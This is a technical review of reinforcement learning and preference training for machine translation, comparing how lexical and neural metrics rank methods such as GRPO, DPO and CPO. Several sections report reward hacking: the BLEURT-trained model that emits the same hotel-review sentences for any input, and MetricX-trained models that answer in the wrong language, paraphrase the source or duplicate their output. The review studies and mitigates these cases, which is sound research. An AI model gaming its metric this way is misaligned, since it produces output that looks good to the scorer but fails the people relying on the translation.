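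### BLEURT and the hotel reviews

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small conventional models to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, then used minimum risk training to fine-tune each model on one metric at a time. In this method, the model produces 12 candidate translations of a sentence, the metric scores them against the reference, and the update makes the better-scoring candidates more likely.

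When a model was trained to translate English into German with BLEURT as the reward, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to produce clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and staff, whatever the source sentence was. One version of this text appeared 689 times among the 3,003 test translations, and another appeared 386 times. BLEURT gave this kind of text a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the German training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and they suspect that similar data had influenced BLEURT.

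The table shows the percentage change in each metric at the point where the optimised one peaked. COMET here is a 2020 version trained on MQM ratings. Its scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.

| Direction | BLEURT reward: BLEURT | COMET | BLEU | COMET reward: COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0 | −435.0 | −100.0 | +13.4 | +1.7 | −14.8 |
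| English to Chinese | +29.0 | −349.4 | −96.8 | +7.0 | +0.7 | −5.9 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2 | −8.0 | −51.2 | +2.0 | +0.1 | −12.2 |
| German to English | +0.4 | +2.6 | −1.3 | +7.4 | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7 | +12.0 | −7.1 | +16.5 | +0.8 | −7.1 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3 | +1.0 | −3.7 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −2.6 |

Using BLEURT as the reward did serious damage only in translation out of English. Those models had also trained for longer, because BLEURT peaked after 1,400 to 5,750 steps out of English but within 550 steps into English. With COMET as the reward, BLEURT rose and BLEU fell in all six directions, as they did in ALMA's out-of-English results.

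Early in the English-to-German run with BLEURT, before the collapse, the neural metrics rose together while BLEU fell. Disagreement between lexical and neural metrics can therefore precede a collapse, but it does not always lead to one, as the COMET runs show.

Mixing in the SFT loss, with a weight of 40% to 60%, prevented the collapse. So did combining BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their vectors. With either metric added, the repeated sentences disappeared and scores rose on UniTE, a neural metric not used in the reward.

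Other rewards had looked safer in earlier work by Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024). In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, they used COMET and a QE version of it as rewards for English to German and French. They reported gains on both lexical and neural metrics, which they did not find with MBR decoding.

### How GRPO compares outputs

Most recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each source sentence, the model samples a group of translations, often eight. The reward function scores them all, and each score counts only in relation to the rest of the group:

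advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each update, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model, keeps the changes gradual. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

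Here is a group of four outputs for an English sentence that the model should translate into Chinese. The rewards are MetricX scores in QE mode with the sign reversed, so 0 is the best score and −25 the worst. The rewards for the three faulty outputs come from an example in *Mending the Holes*, and the reward for the correct translation is invented.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Chinese translation | −2.50 | 0.09 |
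| Chinese translation with invented details | −3.70 | −0.89 |
| Japanese translation | −3.59 | −0.80 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 | 1.60 |

The mean is −2.61 and the standard deviation is 1.22. The update would push the model strongly towards paraphrasing the source in English and hardly at all towards the correct translation.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences. Rewards of 82.3, 82.1, 81.9 and 81.7 give the same advantages (1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34) as rewards of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Metrics are poor at ranking good translations against each other, so a model whose translations are all good may learn largely from metric error.

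### Training on MetricX without a reference

The English paraphrase is one of several faults that *Mending the Holes* reports in MetricX's QE mode. The metric also gave good scores to translations in the wrong language and to translations with added or missing content, and it gave a perfect score to a copy of the source. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to write every translation twice, though larger models did not. This version of MetricX can also take a reference, placed after the translation in the input, and it apparently treated the second copy as that reference.

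The team then trained LLaMAX3-8B, a model that covers about 100 languages, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. For translation out of the test languages, the average spBLEU score (BLEU calculated on word pieces) fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

XCOMET also fell almost to zero, but only because the team gave the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language. Without that rule, XCOMET can miss the fault completely. It gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese. A second neural metric might therefore have confirmed a gain that did not exist.

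### WALAR's language and word-alignment checks

The team's remedy, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F, otherwise

The first check uses a language identifier, supplemented by a tool that detects foreign words mixed into a text. The second uses the word-alignment score F. A multilingual encoder matches words in the source with words in the translation. P is the share of the translation's words that have a match, R is the share of the source's words that do, and F = 2PR/(P + R). Added content lowers P and omissions lower R. Neither check needs a reference translation, so training can run on untranslated text.

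If F is 0.8 for the correct translation in the example and 0.6 for the one with invented details, the four rewards become 13.5, 8.3, −25 and −25, and the advantages become 1.14, 0.85, −0.99 and −0.99. The English paraphrase now has a negative advantage. The translation with invented details still has a positive one, because the large penalty for using the wrong language lowers the group's mean reward to about −7. Word alignment therefore has its full effect only when every output is in the right language.

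The team trained three models on 254,000 sentences and tested them in 1,414 translation directions. They ran XCOMET and MetricX in reference-based mode, with the same penalty for output in the wrong language. The averages for these two metrics cover only the languages they support.

| Model | spBLEU: before | After | XCOMET: before | After | MetricX (lower is better): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
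| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 | 19.49 | 64.97 | 71.34 | 7.42 | 5.40 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 | 16.97 | 63.16 | 66.14 | 8.32 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 14.25 | 54.06 | 57.90 | 11.79 | 10.42 |

The gains carried over from MetricX, the optimised metric, to XCOMET, which was held out. LLaMAX3-8B's average score from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. In a small test, native speakers preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and the old model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

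Part of the agreement between metrics comes from fixing broken output. WALAR reduced the share of LLaMAX3-8B's translations in the wrong language from 7.67% to 4.44%. Since such translations get the minimum score, this reduction alone could explain roughly two of the six points gained on XCOMET.

The averages also hide a few conflicts between metrics. Qwen3-8B lost 0.63 spBLEU points when translating into English, 0.21 into Chinese and 0.07 into Hindi, although XCOMET and MetricX improved in all three cases. TranslateGemma lost 0.09 spBLEU points into Hindi, where its XCOMET score also fell. These losses are much smaller than ALMA's.

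An ablation on LLaMAX3-8B separates the two checks. The languages in the table are the seven in which the team tested every model.

| Reward | spBLEU, out of the seven | XCOMET, out of the seven | spBLEU, into the seven | XCOMET, into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
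| Full WALAR | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

With the language check alone, XCOMET rose well above its starting point, but spBLEU stayed 3 to 5 points below its own. Adding word alignment brought spBLEU back but lowered XCOMET by about half a point. The paper describes full WALAR as the best on both metrics, but this is inconsistent with its own figures.

The team blames the lower spBLEU on added content. Translations averaged 79 word pieces with the language check alone and 65 with full WALAR, compared with 62 in the references. If the team is right, spBLEU detected a real fault that XCOMET missed. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's output was even longer, at 83 word pieces, and had a higher spBLEU score.

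### Adding BLEU to a neural reward

A more direct way to protect BLEU is to reward it. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to reason briefly before translating between English and Chinese. Tan and colleagues later reproduced this method. The reward was BLEU, KIWI-XL or the sum of the two, and XCOMET was held out. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

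| Reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | KIWI-XL | XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | KIWI-XL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| KIWI-XL | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

The KIWI-XL reward lowered BLEU by 8 points when translating out of English and by 1.6 points into English, while XCOMET rose in both directions. The BLEU reward barely changed XCOMET out of English and lowered it by almost 3 points into English. When the two rewards were used together, all three metrics rose. BLEU ended slightly higher than with the BLEU reward alone, and the same happened with the 3-billion-parameter model.

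BLEU probably had more influence than the neural metric, even though the reward weights the two equally. GRPO compares outputs by their total reward, and BLEU usually varies more than a neural score between translations of the same sentence.

For the smaller model, most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the untrained model's score. Under the KIWI-XL reward, its English-to-Chinese BLEU score rose from 15.90 to 24.32. In Tan and colleagues' reproduction, it fell to 22.9 from a baseline nearly twice as high. After training, the two scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

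### A reward model that keeps learning

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. For the reward, they used a model they had trained to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's, rather than an existing metric. It told them apart with 99.5% accuracy. The reward kept rising during training, but GPT-4o's grades for the translations improved and then got worse. Qwen had begun to add content that was not in the source.

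Li and colleagues argue that the reward model had been trained only on Qwen's early translations and could no longer score the new ones reliably. RIVAL therefore retrains it on Qwen's latest output after each round. On the subtitles, the average GPT-4o grade rose from 3.13 to 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third. A held-out CometKiwi score, presumably KIWI-22 since they cite the 2022 paper, kept rising, from 64.03 to 66.49. The GPT-4o grades are not independent of the training, because the reward model had learned to favour GPT-4o's translations.

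In a second experiment, on WMT data, Li and colleagues gave the reward model an extra output that predicts BLEU without a reference. From English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 31.50 to 39.39 and the held-out CometKiwi score from 65.41 to 72.60. Both also rose from Chinese to English. Both fell in each direction between English and German, a language pair that was not part of the training. The metrics agreed throughout, but the BLEU output may not explain this, because the two experiments also used different data and Li and colleagues did not run the WMT training without that output.

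### Agreement without a lexical reward

Some models keep their lexical scores even though no part of the reward measures lexical overlap. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) applied GRPO to two small versions of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model. The reward was the average of a CometKiwi score and LaBSE, which measures how close the source and the translation are in a shared vector space. The held-out metrics were chrF++, COMET-22 and BERTScore.

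For the 600-million-parameter model, chrF++ rose in all 13 target languages, by between 0.10 points for Arabic and 4 or 5 for Traditional Chinese (the paper's figures differ). BERTScore did not fall in any language. COMET-22 rose in ten languages, stayed level in Arabic and Polish, and fell by 0.8 points in Belarusian, where chrF++ rose by 0.55. This was the only clear conflict, and it was the reverse of ALMA's, because the lexical metric rose and the neural one fell.

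Longer training was riskier. Over 10,000 steps, Tibetan translation reached a good score and then collapsed to below 2 chrF++ points. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that the rewards within each group had become almost identical, so dividing by their very small standard deviation turned trivial differences into large updates. Stopping training early avoided the collapse.

They also asked people to compare 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, raters preferred the trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. The raters had no clear preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where chrF++ had risen by less than 2 points.

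A single reward for a whole sentence doesn't identify which words were wrong. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2026), used XCOMET's error marking to reward each word piece separately. A piece gets 8 points if XCOMET finds no error in it, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. They used PPO to train models that had already had SFT. The table shows the change from the SFT models. XCOMET is the optimised metric and the rest are held out.

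| Model and test set | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, English to German, WMT24 | +3.00 | +2.48 | +2.62 | +1.78 | +2.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English to German, WMT24 | +2.00 | +1.26 | +1.87 | +1.71 | +0.55 |
| NLLB, English to German, WMT24 | +1.10 | +1.23 | +0.88 | +1.50 | +1.11 |
| NLLB, English to German, WMT18 | +1.21 | +1.09 | +1.25 | −0.44 | +0.09 |
| NLLB, German to English, WMT18 | +0.94 | +0.69 | +0.91 | +0.14 | −0.23 |
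| NLLB, English to French, IWSLT2017 | +1.10 | +1.16 | +1.17 | +0.95 | −7.52 |
| NLLB, French to English, IWSLT2017 | −0.07 | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.41 | −6.52 |

The Tower result is the best evidence that strong optimisation of a neural metric does not have to lower lexical scores. Its XCOMET gain was well above the level that normally corresponds to 90% agreement with human raters, and both lexical metrics rose too.

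Ramos and colleagues suggest that chrF dropped on the French data because the model produced accurate translations in different words, but that should have lowered BLEU as well. From English to French, every model they trained with a separate XCOMET reward for each word piece scored about 60 on chrF, including one whose BLEU score had dropped to 41.47. A change in output formatting or in how they calculated chrF seems at least as likely an explanation.

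Two professional translators rated 200 of the English-to-German translations from WMT18. They scored the SFT version of NLLB at 64.5 and 54.2 out of 100, and the version trained with error-level rewards at 66.9 and 56.1. A version trained with CPO on XCOMET-ranked pairs scored 59.5 and 53.2. Compared with the SFT version, it gained about a third of a point on both XCOMET and BLEURT but lost 0.77 on BLEU and 1.28 on chrF. In this case, the translators' ratings agreed with the lexical metrics.

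### Restored agreement or one more optimised metric

When BLEU is part of the reward, a rise in BLEU no longer counts as carry-over. That leaves XCOMET, the only metric that Feng and colleagues held out, as the test of the mixed reward in *MT-R1-Zero*. The mixed reward kept about two thirds of the XCOMET gain that KIWI-XL alone had produced from English to Chinese, and all of it from Chinese to English. But XCOMET is closely related to KIWI-XL. In Tan and colleagues' test of a mixed reward, neither MetricX nor ReMedy, both neural metrics outside the COMET family, ended up better than before training. The BLEU term only undid the damage from the neural reward.

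WALAR's word-alignment score allows a cleaner test because it doesn't use the reference. WALAR varied this score's weight in the reward for LLaMAX3-8B and kept the language check.

| Weight of word alignment | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | 5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | 5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | 5.27 |
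| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | 5.35 |

Giving the extra term a weight of 5 raised spBLEU by 5.44 points and XCOMET by 0.41, while the optimised metric, MetricX, got worse. This would be expected if part of the MetricX score had been inflated and the extra term had removed some of the inflation. Up to this weight, the extra term restored agreement between the metrics.

Raising the weight from 5 to 20 increased spBLEU by another 1.39 points and lowered XCOMET by 1.46. In this range, the term acts more like a second target, and the weight determines which metric looks better. The team chose 20 because it trusted spBLEU more for languages with little data, and because training on a neural metric can inflate neural scores. The team had also used spBLEU to choose the training directions, so spBLEU was not fully held out, although training without that selection gave nearly the same scores. Human raters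 have not compared the models trained with weights of 5 and 20, so it is unclear whether the drop in XCOMET reflects a real loss of quality.

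## How the choice of metric changes which training method wins

Developers usually choose between SFT, DPO and CPO by comparing the trained models' automatic scores, but there may be no single winner when lexical and neural metrics disagree. For example, when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used SFT and CPO to train models on the same chosen translations, SFT scored higher on chrF for translation out of English, and CPO scored higher on KIWI-XXL. If they had reported only one of these metrics, the choice of metric could have determined which method they recommended.

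### Ranking the ALMA-13B models

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA with all three methods on the same preference data. The table gives averages over the five languages.

| Training | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | KIWI-XXL, out of English | BLEU, into English | COMET-22, into English | KIWI-XXL, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 35.82 | 84.59 | 81.50 |
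| SFT | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 | 36.53 | 85.01 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 | 35.28 | 84.55 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 35.45 | 85.21 | 82.43 |

Out of English, the order from best to worst on BLEU is untrained, SFT, DPO, CPO. On KIWI-XXL it is CPO, untrained, SFT, DPO. Kendall's tau measures how well two such orders match:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

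Four models make six pairs. The untrained model beats SFT and DPO on both metrics, and SFT beats DPO on both, so the metrics agree on three pairs. They disagree on the three pairs that include CPO, because CPO is last on BLEU and first on KIWI-XXL. Tau is therefore (3 − 3)/6, or 0.

BLEU and KIWI-XXL rank three of the four models in the same order but put the fourth at opposite ends, so the tau of zero doesn't mean that the two rankings are unrelated. With so few models, a small change in scores can also shift tau a lot. SFT leads DPO by only 0.03 BLEU points, and tau would have been −0.33 if DPO had led. However, ALMA-7B gives the same two orders, and therefore the same tau of zero.

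COMET-22 uses the same references as BLEU, but its ranking is much closer to KIWI-XXL's (0.67) than to BLEU's (−0.33), so the use of references doesn't explain the disagreement about CPO.

Into English, SFT is best on BLEU and CPO is best on KIWI-XXL. The two metrics rank four pairs of methods the same way and two pairs differently, which gives a tau of 0.33. However, the conflict over SFT and CPO is much larger out of English, where SFT leads by 3.87 BLEU points and CPO by 3.32 KIWI-XXL points. Human raters would normally agree with gaps this large more than 85% of the time for BLEU and almost 95% of the time for KIWI-XXL, so at least one metric is badly misleading here. Into English, SFT leads by 1.08 BLEU points and CPO by 0.44 KIWI-XXL points, which correspond to only about 65% and 61% agreement. Both are below the usual 80% threshold, so neither method wins into English and the metrics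 don't conflict.

### Four metrics and five methods on MT-PREF

Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) compared more versions of DPO in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. They first asked one linguist for each language pair, English to German and Chinese to English, to rate five systems' translations of 200 sentences. Of the QE metrics they tested against these ratings, the average of two sizes of XCOMET did best overall, but the translation it scored highest was among those the linguist rated highest only 47% of the time for German and 49% for English.

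They then used this average to build MT-PREF, a dataset of about 18,000 preference pairs in 18 translation directions. Each pair contains the best and worst translations from up to six systems. They trained TowerInstruct-7B, an earlier relative of the Tower-v2 models, on these pairs. Plain DPO started from TowerInstruct, a second version started from the model that had already had SFT, and a third added an SFT term to the DPO loss. The table shows averages on WMT23 for German, Chinese and Russian. The XCOMET scores come from the smaller of the two model sizes, and lower MetricX scores are better.

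| Training | chrF, out of English | chrF, into English | COMET, out of English | COMET, into English | XCOMET, out of English | XCOMET, into English | MetricX, out of English | MetricX, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 58.87 | 84.32 | 82.77 | 85.32 | 88.77 | 1.78 | 2.20 |
| SFT | 53.29 | 59.30 | 84.26 | 82.79 | 85.11 | 89.16 | 1.92 | 2.29 |
| DPO after SFT | 53.27 | 59.86 | 84.85 | 83.18 | 85.63 | 89.56 | 1.73 | 2.13 |
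| Plain DPO | 49.90 | 58.34 | 84.64 | 83.05 | 86.14 | 89.73 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| DPO with SFT term | 52.42 | 59.43 | 84.99 | 83.16 | 86.37 | 89.60 | 1.58 | 2.03 |
| CPO | 52.95 | 59.62 | 85.05 | 83.14 | 86.43 | 89.70 | 1.59 | 2.04 |

In translation out of English, SFT has the best chrF score, CPO has the best COMET and XCOMET scores, and plain DPO has the best MetricX score. Agrawal and colleagues used COMET as their main metric and concluded that DPO needs SFT, either beforehand or as part of the loss, to improve translation significantly. They would have concluded the opposite if their main metric had been MetricX, because plain DPO had the best MetricX score in both directions.

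They chose COMET because it agreed with the linguists' ranking of the five systems, but this is weak evidence for trusting it over the other metrics. COMET ordered 18 of 20 system pairs correctly, while chrF and XCOMET each ordered 17, and the check did not include MetricX. In German, the linguist's scores did not differ significantly between the five systems.

Plain DPO had the lowest chrF score in both directions. The probability of both the chosen and the rejected translations fell during training, a displacement that researchers have also measured in general language models. Agrawal and colleagues thought this displacement made the output worse. But MetricX scores suggest better output, and no human raters compared these models.

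The size of the differences also matters. In translation out of English, CPO's COMET score is 0.79 higher than SFT's. If the thresholds for COMET-22 apply, raters normally agree with a difference that large more than 85% of the time. CPO's chrF score is only 0.34 lower than SFT's, which is too little to count against it. But plain DPO's chrF score is 3.39 lower than SFT's, and with a gap that large, raters normally agree more than 90% of the time that SFT is better.

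### Which MT-PREF rankings hold in every direction

The next table shows the best of the six models in each direction.

| Direction | chrF | COMET | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | CPO | CPO | CPO | plain DPO |
| English to Chinese | SFT | DPO after SFT | CPO | plain DPO |
| English to Russian | DPO after SFT | plain DPO | plain DPO | plain DPO |
| German to English | DPO after SFT | DPO after SFT | DPO after SFT | plain DPO |
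| Chinese to English | DPO after SFT | CPO | CPO | plain DPO |
| Russian to English | DPO with SFT term | plain DPO | plain DPO | plain DPO |

On MetricX, plain DPO is best and SFT is worst in all six directions. On COMET, three methods win two directions each. In translation out of English, CPO wins only into German but has the best COMET average because it comes a close second into Chinese and Russian.

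CPO also beats SFT on all three neural metrics in all six translation directions, and on chrF in five of them. The exception is English to Chinese, where SFT leads by 1.48 chrF points. That lead gives SFT the better chrF average out of English, even though CPO leads by 0.46 in German and 0.01 in Russian. The evidence for ranking CPO above SFT is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among the preference methods.

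The loss may not be the only cause, because SFT ran for one pass over the data, while the preference methods ran for three with a much lower learning rate and a different optimiser.

### The same method with different pairs

Training data can also make a method look good or bad on a metric. Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on the preference pairs that Xu and colleagues had built for ALMA. For translation out of English, chrF fell from 52.25 to 49.87, whereas training on MT-PREF raised it to 52.95. COMET was almost the same with both datasets (84.89 and 85.05), and MetricX was better with the ALMA pairs (1.42 versus 1.59).

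When the team relabelled MT-PREF with XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, the two metrics used to label the ALMA pairs, chrF was still 52.87, so the labelling metric was not the cause. They suspect the candidate systems. In the ALMA data, GPT-4 often supplied the chosen translation, and the chosen translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs made TowerInstruct's output longer too. The two datasets also use different source texts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate systems.

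### What an average over languages can hide

Xu and colleagues base their argument that metrics are hard to game partly on SFT's failure in translation from English, where the average KIWI-XXL score fell by 0.24 points. But the score rose by 0.55 for Chinese and 0.21 for German, hardly changed for Russian, and fell by 0.78 for Czech and 1.20 for Icelandic, so with a different set of languages they could have reported that SFT worked.

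Icelandic also affects the ranking into English. CPO ranks third of the four ALMA models on average BLEU, but last when Icelandic is excluded. Tau between BLEU and KIWI-XXL then falls from 0.33 to 0, the same as out of English. The two metrics therefore agree better on the ranking into English than out of English only when Icelandic is included.

SFT lowered ALMA's BLEU score by 0.97 points for translation out of English and raised it by 0.71 points for translation into English. Averaged over all ten translation directions, these changes nearly cancel, leaving a drop of just 0.13 points, which looks like no effect.

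A large average gain can also come mostly from one language. In Wang and colleagues' M²PO experiments, CPO beat SFT on GemmaX2-9B by an average of 0.80 XCOMET points. The gain was 1.36 from English to Japanese and 2.02 from Japanese to English, but only 0.10 from English to Chinese and 0.04 from English to German. Japanese accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and no other language passes the 1.24-point threshold in either direction.

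### Method comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that lexical and neural metrics sometimes rank methods differently. Dragomir and colleagues found that when GemmaX2-9B translated out of English, CPO came last on BLEU but second on COMET-22. The second place means little, because CPO leads DPOP, the version of DPO that protects the chosen translation, by only 0.03 COMET-22 points. DPOP leads CPO by 1.87 BLEU, and a BLEU difference of that size normally agrees with human raters about 75% of the time. Together, the scores favour DPOP.

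Their results for Qwen2.5-7B show the reverse problem, in which the metrics agree but the directions don't.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | BLEU, into English | COMET-22, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | 24.43 | 82.90 | 33.06 | 87.42 |
| CPO | 27.68 | 83.93 | 31.66 | 86.36 |
| ARPO | 30.41 | 85.64 | 32.12 | 86.71 |

On both metrics, DPOP ranks last when translating out of English and first when translating into English. Averaging the two directions would put ARPO first on both metrics and hide DPOP's win. Dragomir and colleagues trained each model three times, so their results also show how much scores vary by chance. Into English, DPOP leads ARPO by 0.94 BLEU points, but its own score had a standard deviation of 0.76 across runs. On Gemma2-9B, DPOP's standard deviation out of English was 4.23 points, enough to change its place in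 a ranking based on single runs.

The effect of the paper's main proposal, showing the model easier pairs first, also depends on the metric. For GemmaX2-9B trained with CPO, this ordering raised BLEU for translation out of English from 36.36 to 37.69 but lowered COMET-22 from 89.04 to 88.87. These figures contradict the paper's description of consistent improvements on both metrics, although the COMET-22 loss is very small.

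Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also compared GRPO with SFT. In Japanese, the two gave nearly the same chrF++ score, but GRPO raised COMET-22 by 1.8 points and SFT by 0.6, a convincing difference. In Arabic, SFT was better, raising chrF++ by 1.27 after three passes over the data, compared with 0.10 for GRPO. SFT also had the advantage of being trained on human translations of the sentences, while GRPO used only the sources.

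A lexical metric can penalise a method for doing what its task requires. *SimPOTrans* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a speech translation model to simultaneous translation, where the system must start before the speaker has finished. The adapted model did better on COMET and MetricX but much worse on BLEU. In one example, the original model followed the word order of the reference and scored 54.2 BLEU. The adapted model kept closer to the speaker's order, conveyed the core meaning and scored 30.8. A reference that follows the speaker's order would make BLEU a fairer test.

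In other cases the metrics agree. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) compares three methods for translating images of historical Vietnamese manuscripts, all starting from the same SFT model. DPO raised BLEU by 14.6 points over that model, PPO by 14.1 and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, by 13.7. The order was the same on a measure of similarity in meaning. The half-point gap in BLEU between DPO and PPO is too small to establish a winner.

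Several studies without lexical scores also disagree about the best method:

- *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025) reports that CPO scored below SFT on XCOMET for Lebanese Arabic in every set-up, so CPO does not always win even on a neural metric.
- In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), every version of DPO scored 2 to 3 points below SFT on a 100-point scale called CEA100, while GRPO with a trained reward model scored 1.51 above it.
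- *GRRM* (2026) compares its own GRPO model with SeedX-PPO, a rival system. Into English, SeedX-PPO was generally ahead on BLEURT, but the GRPO model matched or beat it according to an LLM judge.
- Wang and colleagues found CPO best of five preference methods on an LLM-based measure of how much of the source a translation covers, and SimPO best on XCOMET. The leads were 0.07 and 0.15 points, so neither result separates the two methods.

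Which method is best can also depend on which kind of error matters. In Dhaipule and colleagues' English-to-Hindi tests, their StalePO method had the best overall pass rate, but SFT was best for accuracy. SFT raised the accuracy pass rate by 1.5 percentage points, while StalePO lowered it. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments confirmed StalePO's overall gain (13.8 points) and its accuracy loss (3.5 points). A company translating marketing copy and one translating medical instructions could reasonably choose different methods.

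### What a comparison has to report

To attribute a result to the training method, a paper has to use the same source sentences and preference pairs for every method and tune each one equally well. Dhaipule and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each method. If one method gets three passes over the data and another gets one, the paper should at least test whether the difference matters. It should also report the untrained model's scores, so that readers can tell whether the winning method improved the model or only made it worse by less than the others did.

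Papers should also state which metric selected the training pairs, and report at least one lexical metric and one neural metric from outside the optimised family. If an LLM acts as the judge, the paper should say whether the judge is related to any of the systems. *Tower+* found that reward models built on Gemma 2 tended to overrate Gemma 2's own output.

Researchers should choose the main metric before they see the results and give evidence that it works for similar systems. On MT-PREF, someone choosing the metric afterwards could have declared SFT, CPO or plain DPO the winner for translation out of English. Averaging the metrics into an ensemble does not avoid this choice, because the weight given to each metric helps decide the winner.

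Papers should report results for each direction alongside any average, as well as the variation between training runs. Differences should be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. For ALMA-13B into English, the results don't separate SFT from CPO. Out of English, BLEU and KIWI-XXL strongly support opposite conclusions, so naming a winner would require human ratings of the SFT and CPO models in those directions.

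When researchers publish their translations, others can check the scores and add new metrics. Agrawal and colleagues could evaluate ALMA-13B-R on chrF and MetricX because Xu and colleagues had released its WMT23 output. The scores still need checking, because Agrawal and colleagues' own tables conflict. In the table of averages, ALMA-13B-R has a MetricX score of 1.30 for translation from English, the best of all 13 models, and Google Translate has 1.55, but the scores for the individual directions average 1.55 for ALMA-13B-R and 1.30 for Google Translate.
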